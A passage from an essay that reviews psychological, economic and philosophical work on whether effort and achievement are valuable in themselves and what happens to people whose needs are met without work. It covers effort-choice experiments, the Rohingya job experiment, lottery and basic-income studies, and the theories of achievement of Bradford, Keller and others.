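Together, the studies showed a slight preference for effort, but it disappeared when Wu and colleagues tried some other rules for excluding participants. Their main analysis left out nearly half of the people they recruited, many because they admitted doing something else during the experiment, so it missed people who got so bored that they picked up their phones. The safer conclusion is that people didn't generally avoid effort when the alternative was to do nothing.

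Participants also lost interest in effort as the studies went on. In the laboratory study, they chose the task about half the time over the first 40 choices, but only 40% of the time over all 100. In most of the studies, they rated doing nothing as more boring than the task, so they may have chosen the task to escape boredom. Wu and colleagues interpret the results as showing that boredom can be as unpleasant as effort, or even more so.

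The researchers also considered whether people worked because they felt they owed it to them in return for being paid. In the two picture studies, the researchers randomly gave some participants 50% more money, but the extra pay made no significant difference to how often people chose to count.

No fixed set of values for these tasks fits all the results easily. People preferred adding 3 over doing nothing, but were either indifferent between adding 1 and doing nothing or slightly preferred doing nothing. This suggests they should prefer adding 3 over adding 1, but when Wu and colleagues offered both, people preferred adding 1. Each study had different participants and the effects were small, so the pattern may be partly chance. If it is real, how much people dislike a task depends on what else they could be doing. They may find adding 3 a nuisance when they could do an easier sum, but welcome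 the distraction when the alternative is a blank screen.

The studies in which people watched the computer are harder to explain by boredom alone, because people had something to look at and still chose the task more often than in any of the other studies. But they rated watching as more boring than doing the task. Wu and colleagues suggest that people may also have missed the sense of being in control. If so, they wanted to do something themselves, which doesn't require working hard.

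### Effort and the feeling of meaning

People may find an activity meaningful without enjoying it. In *Experimental Evidence That Exerting Effort Increases Meaning* (2025), Aidan Campbell, Yiyi Wang and Michael Inzlicht argue that working harder makes people find a task more meaningful. Campbell told the Rotman School of Management that preliminary results showed this effect regardless of individual differences, but that people seemed to like a challenge only up to a point.

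*Effortful leisure is a source of meaning in everyday life* (Campbell, Depow and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 2,569 people on whether demanding leisure could replace some of the meaning people lose as they spend less time at work. People rated demanding activities as more meaningful than easy ones, but less enjoyable. This may be why someone can be glad to have learned the cello and still dread practising.

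These findings count against one version of the psychological reading, that people strive only for enjoyment, but not against the reading in general, because a feeling of meaning is also a good that people experience. A hedonist might also say that a sense of meaning is a subtler kind of pleasure, which people overlook when they rate their enjoyment on a questionnaire.

It is also unclear why hard work can make a task feel meaningful. Someone who works hard at a pointless task may tell herself afterwards that it must have mattered, as Aronson and Mills's students did about the discussion group. Or she may find the task meaningful because hard work makes her pay attention. In *Meaning and attention intertwined*, Tam, Van Tilburg and colleagues (2025) linked attention with a sense of meaning in five studies with 1,654 people. If attention produces this feeling, an absorbing film might give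 it to her without effort. Researchers could test this by comparing a hard task with an easy one that people find equally absorbing.

### How to isolate the value of effort

In the full version of their formula, Inzlicht and colleagues multiply the value of each outcome by the chance of reaching it, but they count the cost and value of effort in full whether or not the effort succeeds. An experimenter could therefore vary people's chances of success to test whether they value the effort or the product.

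Someone who values effort itself should lose less interest when success becomes less likely than someone who values only the result. Suppose the effort of growing tomatoes is a burden of 6 for both Ann and Ben. Ann places no value on the effort itself, but values tomatoes she has grown at 14. Ben values the tomatoes at only 10, but also values the effort itself at 4. While the crop is safe, growing tomatoes has a net value of 8 for both, so they make the same choices. If there is a 50% chance that slugs will eat the whole crop, the net value falls to 7 − 6 = 1 for Ann and 5 − 6 + 4 = 3 for Ben.

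This test would work only if failure were worth nothing to both of them. Inzlicht and colleagues point out that failure can feel worse after a lot of effort, so people might avoid risky projects even if they like the work. The experimenter would also need to offer an easy alternative that was no more boring than the hard task, and keep people's choices private so that they couldn't be trying to impress anyone.

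None of the experiments above meets all these conditions. Clay's experiment on learned industriousness may come closest, though the people who chose harder maths problems without pay may have found them less boring or felt prouder of solving them. Inzlicht and colleagues acknowledge that there is more evidence that people value what effort produces than that they value effort itself.

Some people probably do value effort for its own sake. Psychologists call the tendency to seek out and enjoy hard thinking "need for cognition". Inzlicht and colleagues report that people who score high on it need less reward to take on mental work. In Wu's studies, they also more often chose effort over doing nothing, although the correlation was only 0.16. Effort itself may have substantial value for a few people and almost none for many others.

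### Effort and wasted effort

André and colleagues (2026), in *Do people really avoid effort?*, argue that people dislike wasting effort, not effort itself. They treat effort as a neutral resource, like money, that people spend willingly when they get enough in return. In Neuroscience News' *Humans Avoid Wasted Effort Rather Than Exertion*, Nathalie André says that young children show no natural aversion to effort and learn only gradually to save it. Ten-month-old babies try harder at a problem after watching an adult persevere, and children of about six smile more after succeeding at something difficult than at something easy.

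This is weak evidence that effort is neutral. The babies may have learned from the adult that trying harder works. The six-year-olds smiled after succeeding, so they may have been proud of the result or relieved that the task was over.

André also points out that people prefer the easier option only when the rewards are equal, and stop preferring it once the benefits justify the work. We would expect the same if effort were unpleasant. If tomatoes are worth 10 to the gardener and the effort of growing them takes away 6, she will grow them when she can't get them any other way, whether the 6 stands for an unpleasant feeling or just for energy she could have used elsewhere. To decide between these views, we need to know how effort feels, and David's data on frustration are more direct evidence of that than people's choices.

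Some research on charity fits the idea that people don't value wasted effort. Inzlicht and colleagues describe a "martyrdom effect", in which people give more to a cause when raising the money involves effort or pain. People donated more when a charity event was a five-mile run than when it was a picnic, though making the run longer didn't seem to matter much. But people were less willing to take part in a strenuous event when there was an obvious and easy way to raise money for the same cause, perhaps because they saw no point in unnecessary effort.

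People walk up Snowdon even though a railway runs to the summit. André can say that their effort isn't wasted because they get something from the walk, such as exercise or the views along the way. But if they get the satisfaction of a hard climb, they value the effort itself, and it is no longer just a neutral cost.

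## What happens to people whose needs are met without work

Laboratory tasks last seconds or minutes, and nobody's livelihood depends on them. To learn how years without needing to work would affect people, researchers have studied people who get money in other ways, such as lottery winners and pensioners, and people who lose their jobs. A job provides wages, a routine, company and some standing with neighbours, and each of these groups has lost some of those things and kept others.

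| Group | What they no longer have | What they still have |
|---|---|---|
| Refugees given cash | Some of their poverty | Idle days, unmet basic needs |
| Lottery winners | Some of the need to earn | Usually their job, with its routine, company and standing |
| People in cash trials | Some of the need to earn, for a few years | Usually a low income, and any job they had |
| Retired people | Their job, its routine and their colleagues | An income, and a respectable reason for not working |
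| Unemployed people | Wages, routine, colleagues and standing | The need to earn |

### A job or the same money

Rohingya refugees who fled from Myanmar to Bangladesh may not legally take ordinary jobs there, and many spend hours a day doing nothing. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) used a field experiment to separate the value of a job from the value of its pay. They recruited 745 refugees aged 18 to 45 from 149 camp blocks and randomly assigned each block to a work group, a cash group or a control group.

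People in the work group walked round their block four times a day and recorded on picture sheets what 15 of their neighbours were doing. The work took about two and a half hours a day, three days in an average week, for eight weeks. They earned 150 taka ($1.77) a day, or about 450 taka a week. The cash group received 450 taka a week just for answering a five-minute survey, and the control group answered the same survey for 50 taka. The researchers estimated that 450 taka would at least double what a refugee in the camps could consume in a week.

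Hussam and colleagues combined measures of depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, sociability, control and stability into a single index. By the end, the work group scored 0.21 units higher than the control group. The cash group scored only 0.06 higher, which could easily be chance. Depression was 0.24 standard deviations lower in the work group than in the control group. For comparison, refugees who had lost a friend or relative in the violence in Myanmar were 0.26 standard deviations more depressed at the start of the study than those who had not. The workers also did better on memory and arithmetic tests, where they couldn't improve their scores just by telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. Life satisfaction was the only measure that improved about as much with cash as with work.

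After the eight weeks, Hussam and colleagues offered the workers one more week and asked for the lowest wage they would accept. About 70% were willing to work for nothing (66% in the paper's abstract). The researchers then offered some of these people 200 taka, roughly the average refugee's savings, to answer a short survey instead. Most turned it down, which implies that about 55% of all the workers would rather work unpaid than take the money. The choices were real, and nearly everyone who had asked for the extra week did the work.

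These choices are hard to explain on the survival reading. Most refugees in the camps could not cover their basic needs, yet many of the workers gave up money to walk round in the heat counting neighbours. Hope of another job doesn't seem to explain the choices either, because the researchers had told the workers that this one wouldn't lead to another, and six weeks later they were no more likely than the cash group to have work or to expect it. Half of the participants received a certificate to show employers, but workers who got one felt no better than those who didn't.

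The share who would work without pay is probably higher here than among refugees in general, because the researchers recruited only people willing to work for two months, and only women whose husbands let them take part. The researchers also explained the three groups to everyone and showed each person the random number that decided their group. People in the cash group therefore knew they had missed out on a job, and disappointment could explain some of the difference in well-being.

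It is less clear what the workers got out of the job. They had only about half a conversation more per day than the cash group. Those who had been most idle beforehand did not benefit more than the others, which counts against relief from boredom as the main explanation. Some workers received a calendar marking all their working days in advance, which made no difference to their well-being. But workers without the calendar still had a schedule, which they learned week by week, so this tested whether knowing a routine in advance helps, rather than whether having one does.

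The clearest difference was in how much people thought they mattered to their families. Hussam and colleagues asked them to rank themselves on a scale where the person who brought the most value to the family was a 10. Men ranked themselves higher when they had the job and lower when they received only cash. Women ranked themselves higher in both cases. The researchers suggest that men felt worse about a handout because their community expects them to be breadwinners. If so, free money hurt them partly because of this expectation, which might disappear in a society where nobody was a breadwinner.

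This result fits the psychological reading, in which people work partly for standing. It also fits the conditional reading, because the researchers told the workers that their records would help aid organisations provide services. To tell the two readings apart, the researchers would have needed another group who did the same rounds knowing that their records would be thrown away. If those workers had felt just as good, the job's usefulness would not have been what mattered to them.

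The job didn't require much striving either. It was part-time, and most workers had stopped making mistakes by the third week. Hussam and colleagues point out that the refugees could have organised something similar for themselves, but hadn't. This suggests that they had been missing an employer who wanted the work done, rather than effort.

### Lottery winners

If getting money without working for it were bad for people, lottery winners should be worse off than similar people who didn't win. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed over 3,000 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. They compared only players who had the same chance of winning each prize, so the differences between them should be due to the money.

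Every $100,000 that people won, after tax, raised their life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The effect was small, but it showed no sign of fading, even more than a decade after the win. Winners' happiness and mental health improved by less than half as much, and these changes could be due to chance. Most of the rise in life satisfaction seemed to come from winners being more satisfied with their finances.

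Lindqvist and colleagues compared this with estimates of how unemployment affects people in Britain. Becoming unemployed changed life satisfaction and mental health in the first year by much more than a $100,000 prize does in the long run. People who lose their jobs also lose income, but if losing money hurt as much as winning it helps, the lost income would have to be implausibly large to explain the difference. Lindqvist and colleagues warn that losing money could hurt more than winning it helps.

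Most winners went on working. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues used tax and employment records for a larger group of Swedish lottery players. A prize of a million kronor, about $140,000, reduced a winner's earnings by about 11,000 kronor a year, or 5.5% of average earnings. The reduction began immediately and lasted more than ten years. Winners mostly worked shorter hours, and were no more likely than other players to change their employer or occupation.

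Americans respond more strongly. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2024) found that households earned about 50 cents less for every extra dollar of unearned income. An earlier draft reports that each $100 of winnings reduced yearly earnings by $3.10 in the highest-income quarter of households, but by only $1.30 in the lowest-income quarter. These figures don't show that the highest-income households gave up more hours, because they lose more earnings for each hour off. People with well-paid jobs may still be more reluctant to cut back, perhaps because they find their work more fulfilling.

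We can't conclude that winners kept working because they loved it. A prize of $140,000 is about three years' income for the median household in Lindqvist's survey, so most winners still needed their wages. Only eight of the people who answered had won more than a million dollars.

The closest thing to a test of a guaranteed living is a Swedish lottery that pays some winners between $1,400 and $7,000 a month for 10 to 50 years. Lindqvist and colleagues surveyed 378 of these winners, but found clear evidence of a benefit only among people who had won a lump sum. The monthly income may still have helped, because the researchers compared winners of larger and smaller monthly prizes and so could not detect a benefit that all of them shared.

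### Guaranteed incomes

Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) tested regular payments directly. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, they compared 1,000 low-income Americans who received an unconditional $1,000 a month for three years with 2,000 who received $50 a month. According to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*, most of the money came from OpenAI, whose co-founder Sam Altman has often said that people may need a basic income if AI takes over their work.

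Vivalt and colleagues report that the recipients' other income fell by about $2,000 a year compared with the control group's, or about 18 cents for every extra dollar they received. The recipients didn't make up for it with other productive activities, and the number who completed degrees didn't increase significantly. They reported higher well-being than the control group in the first year, but not after that.

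The Americans still had to worry about money, so their experience doesn't show that people soon get used to not having to worry about it. Their average household income was $29,000 before the payments, and they knew the payments would end. The Swedish winners, who were still more satisfied with their lives many years later, could keep what they had won. A $100,000 prize spread over 20 years comes to about $6,000 a year, half of what the Americans received, so security may matter more than the amount.

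A smaller German trial, which gave just over 100 people living alone €1,200 a month for three years, had more encouraging results. Researchers at the institute DIW Berlin reported in 2025 that they were more satisfied with their lives than a comparison group and kept working about 40 hours a week on average. But the recipients too knew when the money would stop, so giving up a career would have been a considerable risk.

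Many other American cities and charities have run trials of this kind. Corinth and Mayhew (2026) review them using the Stanford Basic Income Lab's definition, which covers "any program that disburses regular, unconditional cash payments". Payments can meet this definition and still be far too small to live on. They focus on how many recipients had jobs. This shows whether people stop working when they get free money, but not whether those who stop live well.

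### Retirement

Retired people have stopped working, and most have an income for life. But many retire because they are ill, so researchers can't simply compare pensioners with workers of the same age.

In *Changing Identity* (2014), Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb followed the same people in Germany over time. Unemployed people became substantially more satisfied with their lives when they retired, while the satisfaction of people who retired from a job changed little on average. Retiring doesn't give an unemployed person a routine or colleagues. Hetschko and colleagues think unemployed people feel better after retiring because nobody expects a pensioner to work. They may also be relieved that they no longer have to look for a job, or that their income is now secure. Even so, this is some of the best evidence that people can be fairly content without work when there is no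 shame in not working.

In *Mental Retirement* (2010), Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis compared the United States, England and 11 other European countries, and found that people in their early sixties did worse on memory tests in countries where people retire earlier. They used differences in pension rules to argue that early retirement was the cause. If they are right, people who are satisfied without a job may still be losing some of their abilities without noticing, which matters to anyone who values competence as well as contentment.

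### Losing a job

The best-known study of unemployment is *Marienthal* (1933), by Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel. Marienthal was an Austrian village that depended on a textile factory. When the factory closed, most families had to live on meagre relief payments. The villagers had plenty of free time but did less with it. They borrowed about half as many library books as before, even though borrowing had become free. Men dawdled in the street and had trouble saying how they had spent the day. Women still had a household to run, so their days stayed more structured, but they missed the factory too. Hussam and colleagues quote one woman who longed to go back and said, "It's not only for the money".

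Jahoda later listed five things that a job provides besides pay: a structure for the day, regular contact with people outside the family, a share in a common purpose, status and identity, and regular activity. Only the last has much to do with effort, and people can be active without doing anything difficult. If Jahoda was right, people suffer without a job mainly because they lose goods that striving often brings, as the psychological reading says. She also thought a job provides these things whether or not people want them. That would explain why free time is a poor substitute, since someone without a job who wants to meet friends every morning has to keep arranging it.

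The psychologist David Fryer objected that poverty and insecurity are enough to explain why unemployed people become passive, since people who are short of money can't plan ahead. The Marienthal study partly supports him, because the families who coped worst were generally those with the least money. But his argument doesn't easily explain why the Rohingya workers felt so much better than refugees who received the same amount of money.

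People may need only about a day's work a week to get these benefits. Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues (2019) followed more than 70,000 people in Britain for *A Shorter Working Week for Everyone*. Among those who went from no job to up to eight hours of paid work a week, the risk of mental health problems was about 30% lower on average. Working longer didn't lower the risk further. The Rohingya workers also did only about seven and a half hours a week.

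If people benefited from effort itself, they would probably gain more from three days' work than from one, at least until they were tired. The finding that one day is enough makes more sense if people need to belong to a workplace and be able to say they have a job. But Kamerāde and colleagues didn't assign people's hours at random. People who can afford to work one day a week may have a partner who earns, or spend the other days on something just as demanding, such as looking after children.

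How badly unemployment hurts also depends on the culture. In *Does a Protestant Work Ethic Exist?* (2013), André van Hoorn and Robbert Maseland analysed surveys of about 150,000 people in 82 societies. Unemployment reduced Protestants' well-being more than other people's, and it did more harm in historically Protestant societies. They take this as evidence of a work ethic that makes people ashamed of not working. Protestant and other societies differ in many ways besides religion, so the cause is hard to establish. But if beliefs about work can increase the harm, a society could reduce it by teaching different beliefs. Unemployment might still hurt people who aren't ashamed of it, but we can't tell from these comparisons how much.

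### When nobody needs to work

All of these people live among others who have to work. If a lottery winner gives up her job, her friends are still busy on weekdays. An unemployed man may feel that his neighbours are paying for him, and they may agree. In a post-scarcity society, the lottery winner's friends would be free too, and nobody could accuse the unemployed man of living at their expense. Studies of unemployment therefore probably exaggerate how bad life without work would be in such a society.

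The rich of earlier centuries show that idleness need not be shameful. In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), the economist Thorstein Veblen described how they showed their rank by avoiding useful work. But this impressed people only because most of them had to work. If everybody were idle, idleness would bring neither shame nor prestige, and people who care about status would have to get it another way.

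Lottery winners and pensioners may make life without need look easier than it would be. A nurse who wins the lottery and keeps her job still has patients who rely on her, and a retired bus driver can look after his grandchildren or drive for a charity. None of the lotteries or cash trials took away people's chance to be useful. In a post-instrumental society, machines could do all such work at least as well, so people would lose that chance along with the need to earn.

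These people also grew up expecting to work for a living. If Eisenberger is right that people learn to like effort by being rewarded for it, those who have never had to work may like it less. They might miss work less than a pensioner does, or be worse at finding something to do instead. We can't learn which from a three-year trial with adults.

Researchers could get closer by giving every household in a remote village enough to live on for life. Not working would then carry less stigma, and the researchers could see whether men still felt they mattered less to their families when the money came without a job. They could also follow children born after the payments began. But the villagers would still buy food and medicine that people elsewhere worked to produce, and any who wanted to be useful could leave and find a job.

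## Why achievement might be good in itself

If one person climbs Everest and another is flown to the summit as a helicopter passenger, both get the same view, but only the climber has achieved anything. (Flying there might be an achievement for the pilot, since it is so difficult that only one person had done it when Bradford wrote *Failure*.) If the climber's achievement is good for her, and not just because she enjoyed it or became famous, something about how she got there must make it good. That could be her effort, her skill, her success in reaching her goal, or how difficult the climb would be for others. Philosophers have defended each of these answers, which differ on whether striving is good for people who fail or whose goal is worthless.

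### Effort and reason

The Simple Product view, as Bradford calls it, holds that an achievement is only as valuable as what it produces. This can explain the value of curing cancer, but it implies that climbing a mountain is wasted effort, because standing on top has no value in itself. A defender could say that the climb is itself the product. Bradford's answer, as Hirji (2018) explains in *Not Always Worth the Effort*, is that if we ask what is so good about the climb, we will mention the tenacity, strength or courage it took, and these all come back to its difficulty.

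Bradford also compares two novelists, in a case that Hassan quotes in full in *Gwen Bradford, Achievement* (2015). Smith has the usual troubles, such as writer's block. Jones has them too, but his house also burns down with several months of his work inside, his dog dies, his wife leaves him, and he suffers from severe depression. Their novels turn out equally good. Bradford thinks Jones's is the greater achievement, so difficulty must add value. She doesn't have to say that Jones is better off than Smith, since he has also lost his home and marriage.

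People usually avoid difficulty, so Bradford needs to explain what is good about it. She appeals to perfectionism, the view that it is good for people to develop and exercise the capacities central to being human. According to von Kriegstein (2016), in *Review of Gwen Bradford*, she looks for capacities that nearly everyone exercises, almost unavoidably, and that seem worth exercising. Nearly every perfectionist includes reason, and Bradford adds the will, meaning the ability to exert effort.

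A difficult climb exercises the will, and a competent one exercises reason, because the climber has to understand what she is doing. The passenger uses hardly any of either. Bradford thinks using both in a single project adds further value, because they form an "organic unity", a whole that is worth more than its parts. Someone who carried rocks all morning and solved chess problems all afternoon might use as much will and reason as the climber but would miss this extra value.

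On this account, an achievement is more valuable the more effort it takes, but only intense effort counts. *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value* (Dunkle, 2019) explains that otherwise, watching mindless television for long enough could be more difficult than a gruelling task. Talent makes no difference, so if a child tries as hard to swim a mile as Michael Phelps tried to win Olympic gold, the two achievements have the same "essential" value, which comes from effort and competence alone. What an achievement produces can still add to its overall value, so curing cancer is worth more than an equally difficult climb.

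The weakest part of this theory is the claim that exercising the will is good. Bradford includes the will partly because it seems worth exercising, so she can't use its place on the list to show that effort is worthwhile. Von Kriegstein adds that readers who agree that the will is valuable may be thinking of the will to act morally, not the sheer ability to push oneself.

Von Kriegstein's broader complaint in *Perfection and Success* is that perfectionists recommend their theory because it explains why familiar goods are good, but choose its details to make it do so. He also asks us to suppose that discriminating against outsiders turned out to be a central human capacity. Few people would conclude that exercising it was good, so perfectionists need some other reason to think that using a capacity is good just because it is central to being human.

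### Failure

Suppose the climber turns back just below the summit. Bradford says that many failures are achievements, although Hassan takes her to be saying that people must reach their goal to achieve anything. In Bradford's partly fictional version of the invention of the telephone, Alexander Graham Bell was trying to make a hearing aid for his wife and mother. He failed, but what he did was still difficult and competent. The climber, too, got most of the way up Everest with great effort and skill, and by Bradford's standard that is valuable in itself.

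If failures can be good, it is puzzling that people mind them so much. Bradford's more recent answer is that the purpose of practical reason is to reach goals. Success fulfils this purpose and adds value beyond that of the effort. Failure is bad in itself when people end up with what they were trying to avoid. Suppose Frida runs a marathon to finish among the leaders rather than anywhere lower, and Georgia runs it to beat last year's time rather than be slower. Frida would fail if she came 564th, but Georgia could come 564th and still succeed, as long as she ran faster than last year. If a tornado stopped the race, neither would have succeeded or failed.

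Philosophers who accept all this could still disagree about how much success matters. Suppose two of them agree a successful climb is worth 10. One thinks the effort is worth 8, success adds 2, and failure takes away 2, so a failed climb is worth 8 − 2 = 6. The other thinks the effort is worth only 2, success adds 8, and failure takes away 8, so a failed climb is worth 2 − 8 = −6. On a third view, effort is worth nothing unless it succeeds. Bradford leans towards the first view but admits she has no decisive argument for it. Anyone who thinks striving is good in itself has to reject the third view or accept that the value of striving depends on success.

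Von Kriegstein doubts that perfectionism can explain why success matters. He imagines two equally good candidates who submit equally strong applications to the University of Southern California in successive years. The university accepts the first but rejects the second, because it has set aside more places for rowers in the second year. The first has achieved something that the second hasn't, yet they have used their abilities equally well. Even if practical reason aims at success, it doesn't follow that people who succeed have exercised it better. Bradford can reply that success is good in addition to the exercise of one's capacities. But then that exercise no longer explains all the value of an achievement, and perfectionism loses some of its appeal as a simple theory.

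### Reaching a goal or outdoing others

Simon Keller (2004), in *Welfare and the Achievement of Goals*, starts from goals instead of capacities. On the Instrumental View, reaching a goal is good for people only if it gets them something that would have been good for them anyway. A hedonist, for example, would say that someone whose goal is to eat gravel benefits from reaching it only if it brings them pleasure. On the Restricted View, reaching a goal is good in itself, but only if it is the right sort of goal or the person chose it in the right way. Keller rejects both views because he thinks reaching any goal makes people better off in one respect, even if the goal is irrational, immoral or self-destructive. He also thinks the benefit is greater when the goal takes more effort to reach.

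If the passenger only wanted to stand on the summit, Keller's view implies that she benefits from getting there, though less than the climber does. If the climber wanted to climb the mountain, a helicopter ride wouldn't have given her what she wanted. This plausibly explains why people refuse shortcuts. But the view also seems to imply that people benefit from aiming low, since modest goals are easier to reach. Hirji raises this problem for anyone who defines achievement as reaching one's goals. Keller can reply that reaching modest goals usually takes little effort and so does people little good.

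Thomas Hurka holds in *Perfectionism* (1993) that people exercise the capacity for practical reason well when they reach their goals and had good grounds for expecting to. A climber who plans her route and reaches the top does this, unlike a tourist who gets there by luck. Hurka's list of capacities doesn't include the will, as Bradford's does, so his theory gives less direct support to the idea that effort is good.

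Dunkle agrees with Bradford that difficulty makes achievements valuable, but he measures difficulty by how much effort other people would need. Suppose an average treasure takes an average treasure-hunter 100 hours of hard searching, and a certain chest would take 300. Finding that chest is a valuable achievement, even for someone who finds it in a day. The same applies outside contests. A philosopher who writes a groundbreaking book has done something difficult if most philosophers would have had to work unusually hard to write it.

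This allows for a surprising amount of luck. Bradford thinks a man who follows a dowsing rod through the desert and trips over a treasure hasn't achieved anything, because he isn't competent. Dunkle thinks he has, if the treasure was hard to find. He compares the man to Jack, an average baseball player who misjudges where a pitcher's infamous curveball is heading and also swings lower than he meant to, so that the two mistakes cancel out and he hits a home run. Jack's home run seems like an achievement, but his years of learning to hit brought him close enough for luck to help, whereas the dowser's method contributed nothing. So Dunkle's example shows that an achievement can involve luck, but not that it can happen without competence.

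### When success comes easily

Suppose a great violinist plays one of Paganini's caprices without effort. On Bradford's account, the performance isn't an achievement for him, however well he plays. She says it is an achievement by the standards of other violinists, who would find it difficult. She could also say that his real achievement was becoming so good.

Hirji doubts that the years of practice are all that matters. If the violinist had injured his wrist just before the concert, he would have practised just as much but achieved less. In a similar example from Dunkle, two painters, Helga and Liam, have learned to work calmly and methodically, and for several years their careers are identical. Then Helga paints a picture that starts a new movement in art, and it takes her less effort than usual. She has surely achieved more than Liam, though she hasn't tried harder.

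Bradford can say that the concert and the painting are valuable as products, which would explain why something is missing without them. But Hirji thinks the violinist would also be right to take pride in how easily he plays, because his ease shows how far he has developed his skill. She compares him to Aristotle's virtuous person, who does the right thing gladly, without having to fight temptation as a merely self-controlled person does. If perfectionists care about developing human capacities, it would be odd for them to think less of someone who has developed one so fully.

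Von Kriegstein (2017), in *Effort and Achievement*, replies that people who admire effortless success are admiring ability, not achievement. This may be true of students who boast about passing exams without studying. The reply is less convincing for the violinist, who has the same ability whether or not he injures his wrist.

Hirji proposes that an achievement is a competent process that tests the limit of one of a person's capacities. These capacities probably include creativity and physical ability as well as reason and the will. The violinist achieves something when he plays a very demanding piece, even if he finds it easy, but not when he plays a nursery rhyme. Hirji admits that the idea of a limit is vague, and she has no way to rank a triumph of willpower against one of musicianship. But her theory fits these cases better than Bradford's does.

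It also gives less support to the idea that striving is good in itself. If the effortless concert is as great an achievement as a laborious one, excellence is what makes it good, and the striving that made the violinist excellent was a means to that. Dunkle goes further and holds that an achievement's value never depends on how hard the person actually tried.

### Handicaps and hardship

If difficulty makes achievements more valuable, people could increase the value of theirs by making their tasks harder. Dunkle imagines a writer who injects himself with capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn, before starting an essay. Bradford points out that pain would usually make him write less competently, and that achievement isn't the only thing worth having. But her theory implies that if he wrote just as well, the injection would make his essay a greater achievement.

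*The Intrinsic Value of Achievements* (2017) describes a researcher whose handicap harms other people. She cures cancer several years late because she ignored all previous studies and turned down funding. Bradford can say that her achievement was greater but that the harm from the delay far outweighed the gain. This explains why we would condemn the researcher, but the writer's injection harms only him, and it still doesn't seem to improve his achievement.

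Hassan distinguishes difficulty that belongs to a task from difficulty that only gets in the way. Weightlifters who want a harder challenge add weight to the bar rather than numb their fingers. This seems right, but it undermines Bradford's case of the two novelists. Jones's house fire was no more part of writing a novel than the capsaicin injection was part of writing an essay. If the injection doesn't make the essay a greater achievement, it is hard to see why the fire should make the novel one.

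Jones is better described as having achieved two things. He did as well as Smith as a novelist, and he also kept going through a terrible year, which took more willpower. Hirji describes him this way, and Dunkle says something similar about the guitarist Django Reinhardt, who lost the use of two fingers. The injury doesn't make Reinhardt's music a greater achievement, since he played with ease by the time he made it. Learning to play again was a separate and exceptionally difficult achievement.

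Hirji's strongest argument is about hardship that people don't choose. She adapts a story from Virginia Woolf about William and Judith, a brother and sister in Elizabethan England who are equally gifted poets. William goes to school and then to London, where he writes masterpieces. Judith's family keeps her busy with chores and marries her off against her will. She writes sonnets on scraps of paper when she can, but without time or education, she never writes anything very good. If she struggled more than William, Bradford's theory implies that her achievement has more essential value than his, and more than it would have had if she had been free to write great poetry.

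Bradford could reply that we undervalue Judith's determination, and that William's poems impress us because they are good literature. Both may be true. But even if brother and sister tried equally hard, Judith lost the chance to become the poet she could have been, and her extra practice at overcoming obstacles doesn't make up for that. This matters for anyone who defends poverty or need on the grounds that it makes people strive. Hardship can demand effort while preventing people from using their other abilities, and then it may leave them with less achievement.

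### The hedonist's reply

All these philosophers think achievement can be good for people apart from any pleasure it brings. Bradford argues that hedonism can't distinguish between achieving something and merely having the experience of achieving it. Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that could give people any experience they liked. Someone in the machine could feel exactly as if she were climbing Everest, yet most people think she would be missing something.

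Bradford also imagines a utopia, which Dunkle describes, where people can have anything they need at the touch of a button and cure boredom with a pill. She thinks they would still look for challenges, and concludes that difficulty must be worth choosing for its own sake. This is only a guess. People might also take up challenges to feel proud, and if another pill could give them the same feeling, it is less obvious that they would still look for challenges.

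Crisp (2006), in *Hedonism Reconsidered*, wants philosophers to take hedonism more seriously. He names the experience machine as one of the two main objections that turned them against it. His reply, which *Wrongness, Welfarism and Evolution* (2007) discusses, is that evolution can explain why people value accomplishment, and that this casts doubt on whether accomplishment has any value apart from enjoyment. For instance, a group of hunters might have eaten better if its members admired anyone who brought home food. Their descendants could then have come to admire mountaineers, even though mountaineers don't bring home food.

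Like other arguments from a belief's origins, this one only weakens people's intuitions as evidence. But that is a serious problem for Bradford, who relies heavily on intuitions about cases such as Smith and Jones and about which capacities are worth exercising.

Crisp's explanation accounts for people's admiration of ease better than their admiration of effort. A hungry group should most admire the hunter who catches the most food with the least effort, much as people admire the violinist who plays with ease. The explanation has more trouble with why anyone would think more of Jones than of Smith, since their books are equally good. Crisp could add that praising effort encourages people to persevere, which is useful in the long run. That is plausible, but an explanation that accounts for admiring both ease and effort is hard to test.

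Even if we can know from experience that pleasure is good and pain is bad, that doesn't show that nothing else is good or bad in itself. Hedonists therefore need other arguments, such as the simplicity of their theory, to show that achievement has no value of its own. These may not persuade someone who finds it obvious that a real climb is better than a simulated one.

Crisp has another reason to resist the idea that achievement is good in itself. He calls accomplishment a "Trojan Horse" for utilitarians, who would struggle to defend the rest of their theory once they let it in. *Achievement, welfare and consequentialism* (2001) disputes this. Even if Crisp is right, his argument only gives utilitarians a reason to hope that achievement isn't good in itself.

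### Worthless and evil goals

Bradford's theory implies that when Joe spends his life counting blades of grass, his counting is a valuable achievement, because it is difficult and he does it competently. Bradford can add that he is wasting time he could have spent on something better.

Evil goals are a harder problem for Bradford. She thinks an art theft can clearly be an achievement, and she sees no principled way to exclude worse crimes, so she accepts that the Holocaust may have been one. She means only that it was a difficult and competent process with a product, but on her theory, such processes are also valuable.

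She could say that achievements have no value when their product is bad. But then an elaborate practical joke would have no value as an achievement either, which she finds "schoolmarmish". She could instead weigh the good of the effort against the harm, but then a sufficiently difficult atrocity might be good overall. Her solution is to say that combining a fine process with an evil product is itself bad, on top of the badness of the product. Von Kriegstein points out that an evil achievement could still be good overall if it were impressive enough, which is the result she was trying to avoid. It would be simpler to say that effort has no value when the goal is seriously evil. Practical jokes could then still have value as achievements, though someone would have to decide which goals count as seriously evil.

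The theories differ over whether the goal must be worthwhile and whether the person must reach it.

| Theory | What makes an achievement good in itself | Must the goal be worthwhile? | Must the person reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradford | Exercising the will and reason | No | No, though success adds value |
| Keller | Reaching one's goal, especially through effort | No | Yes |
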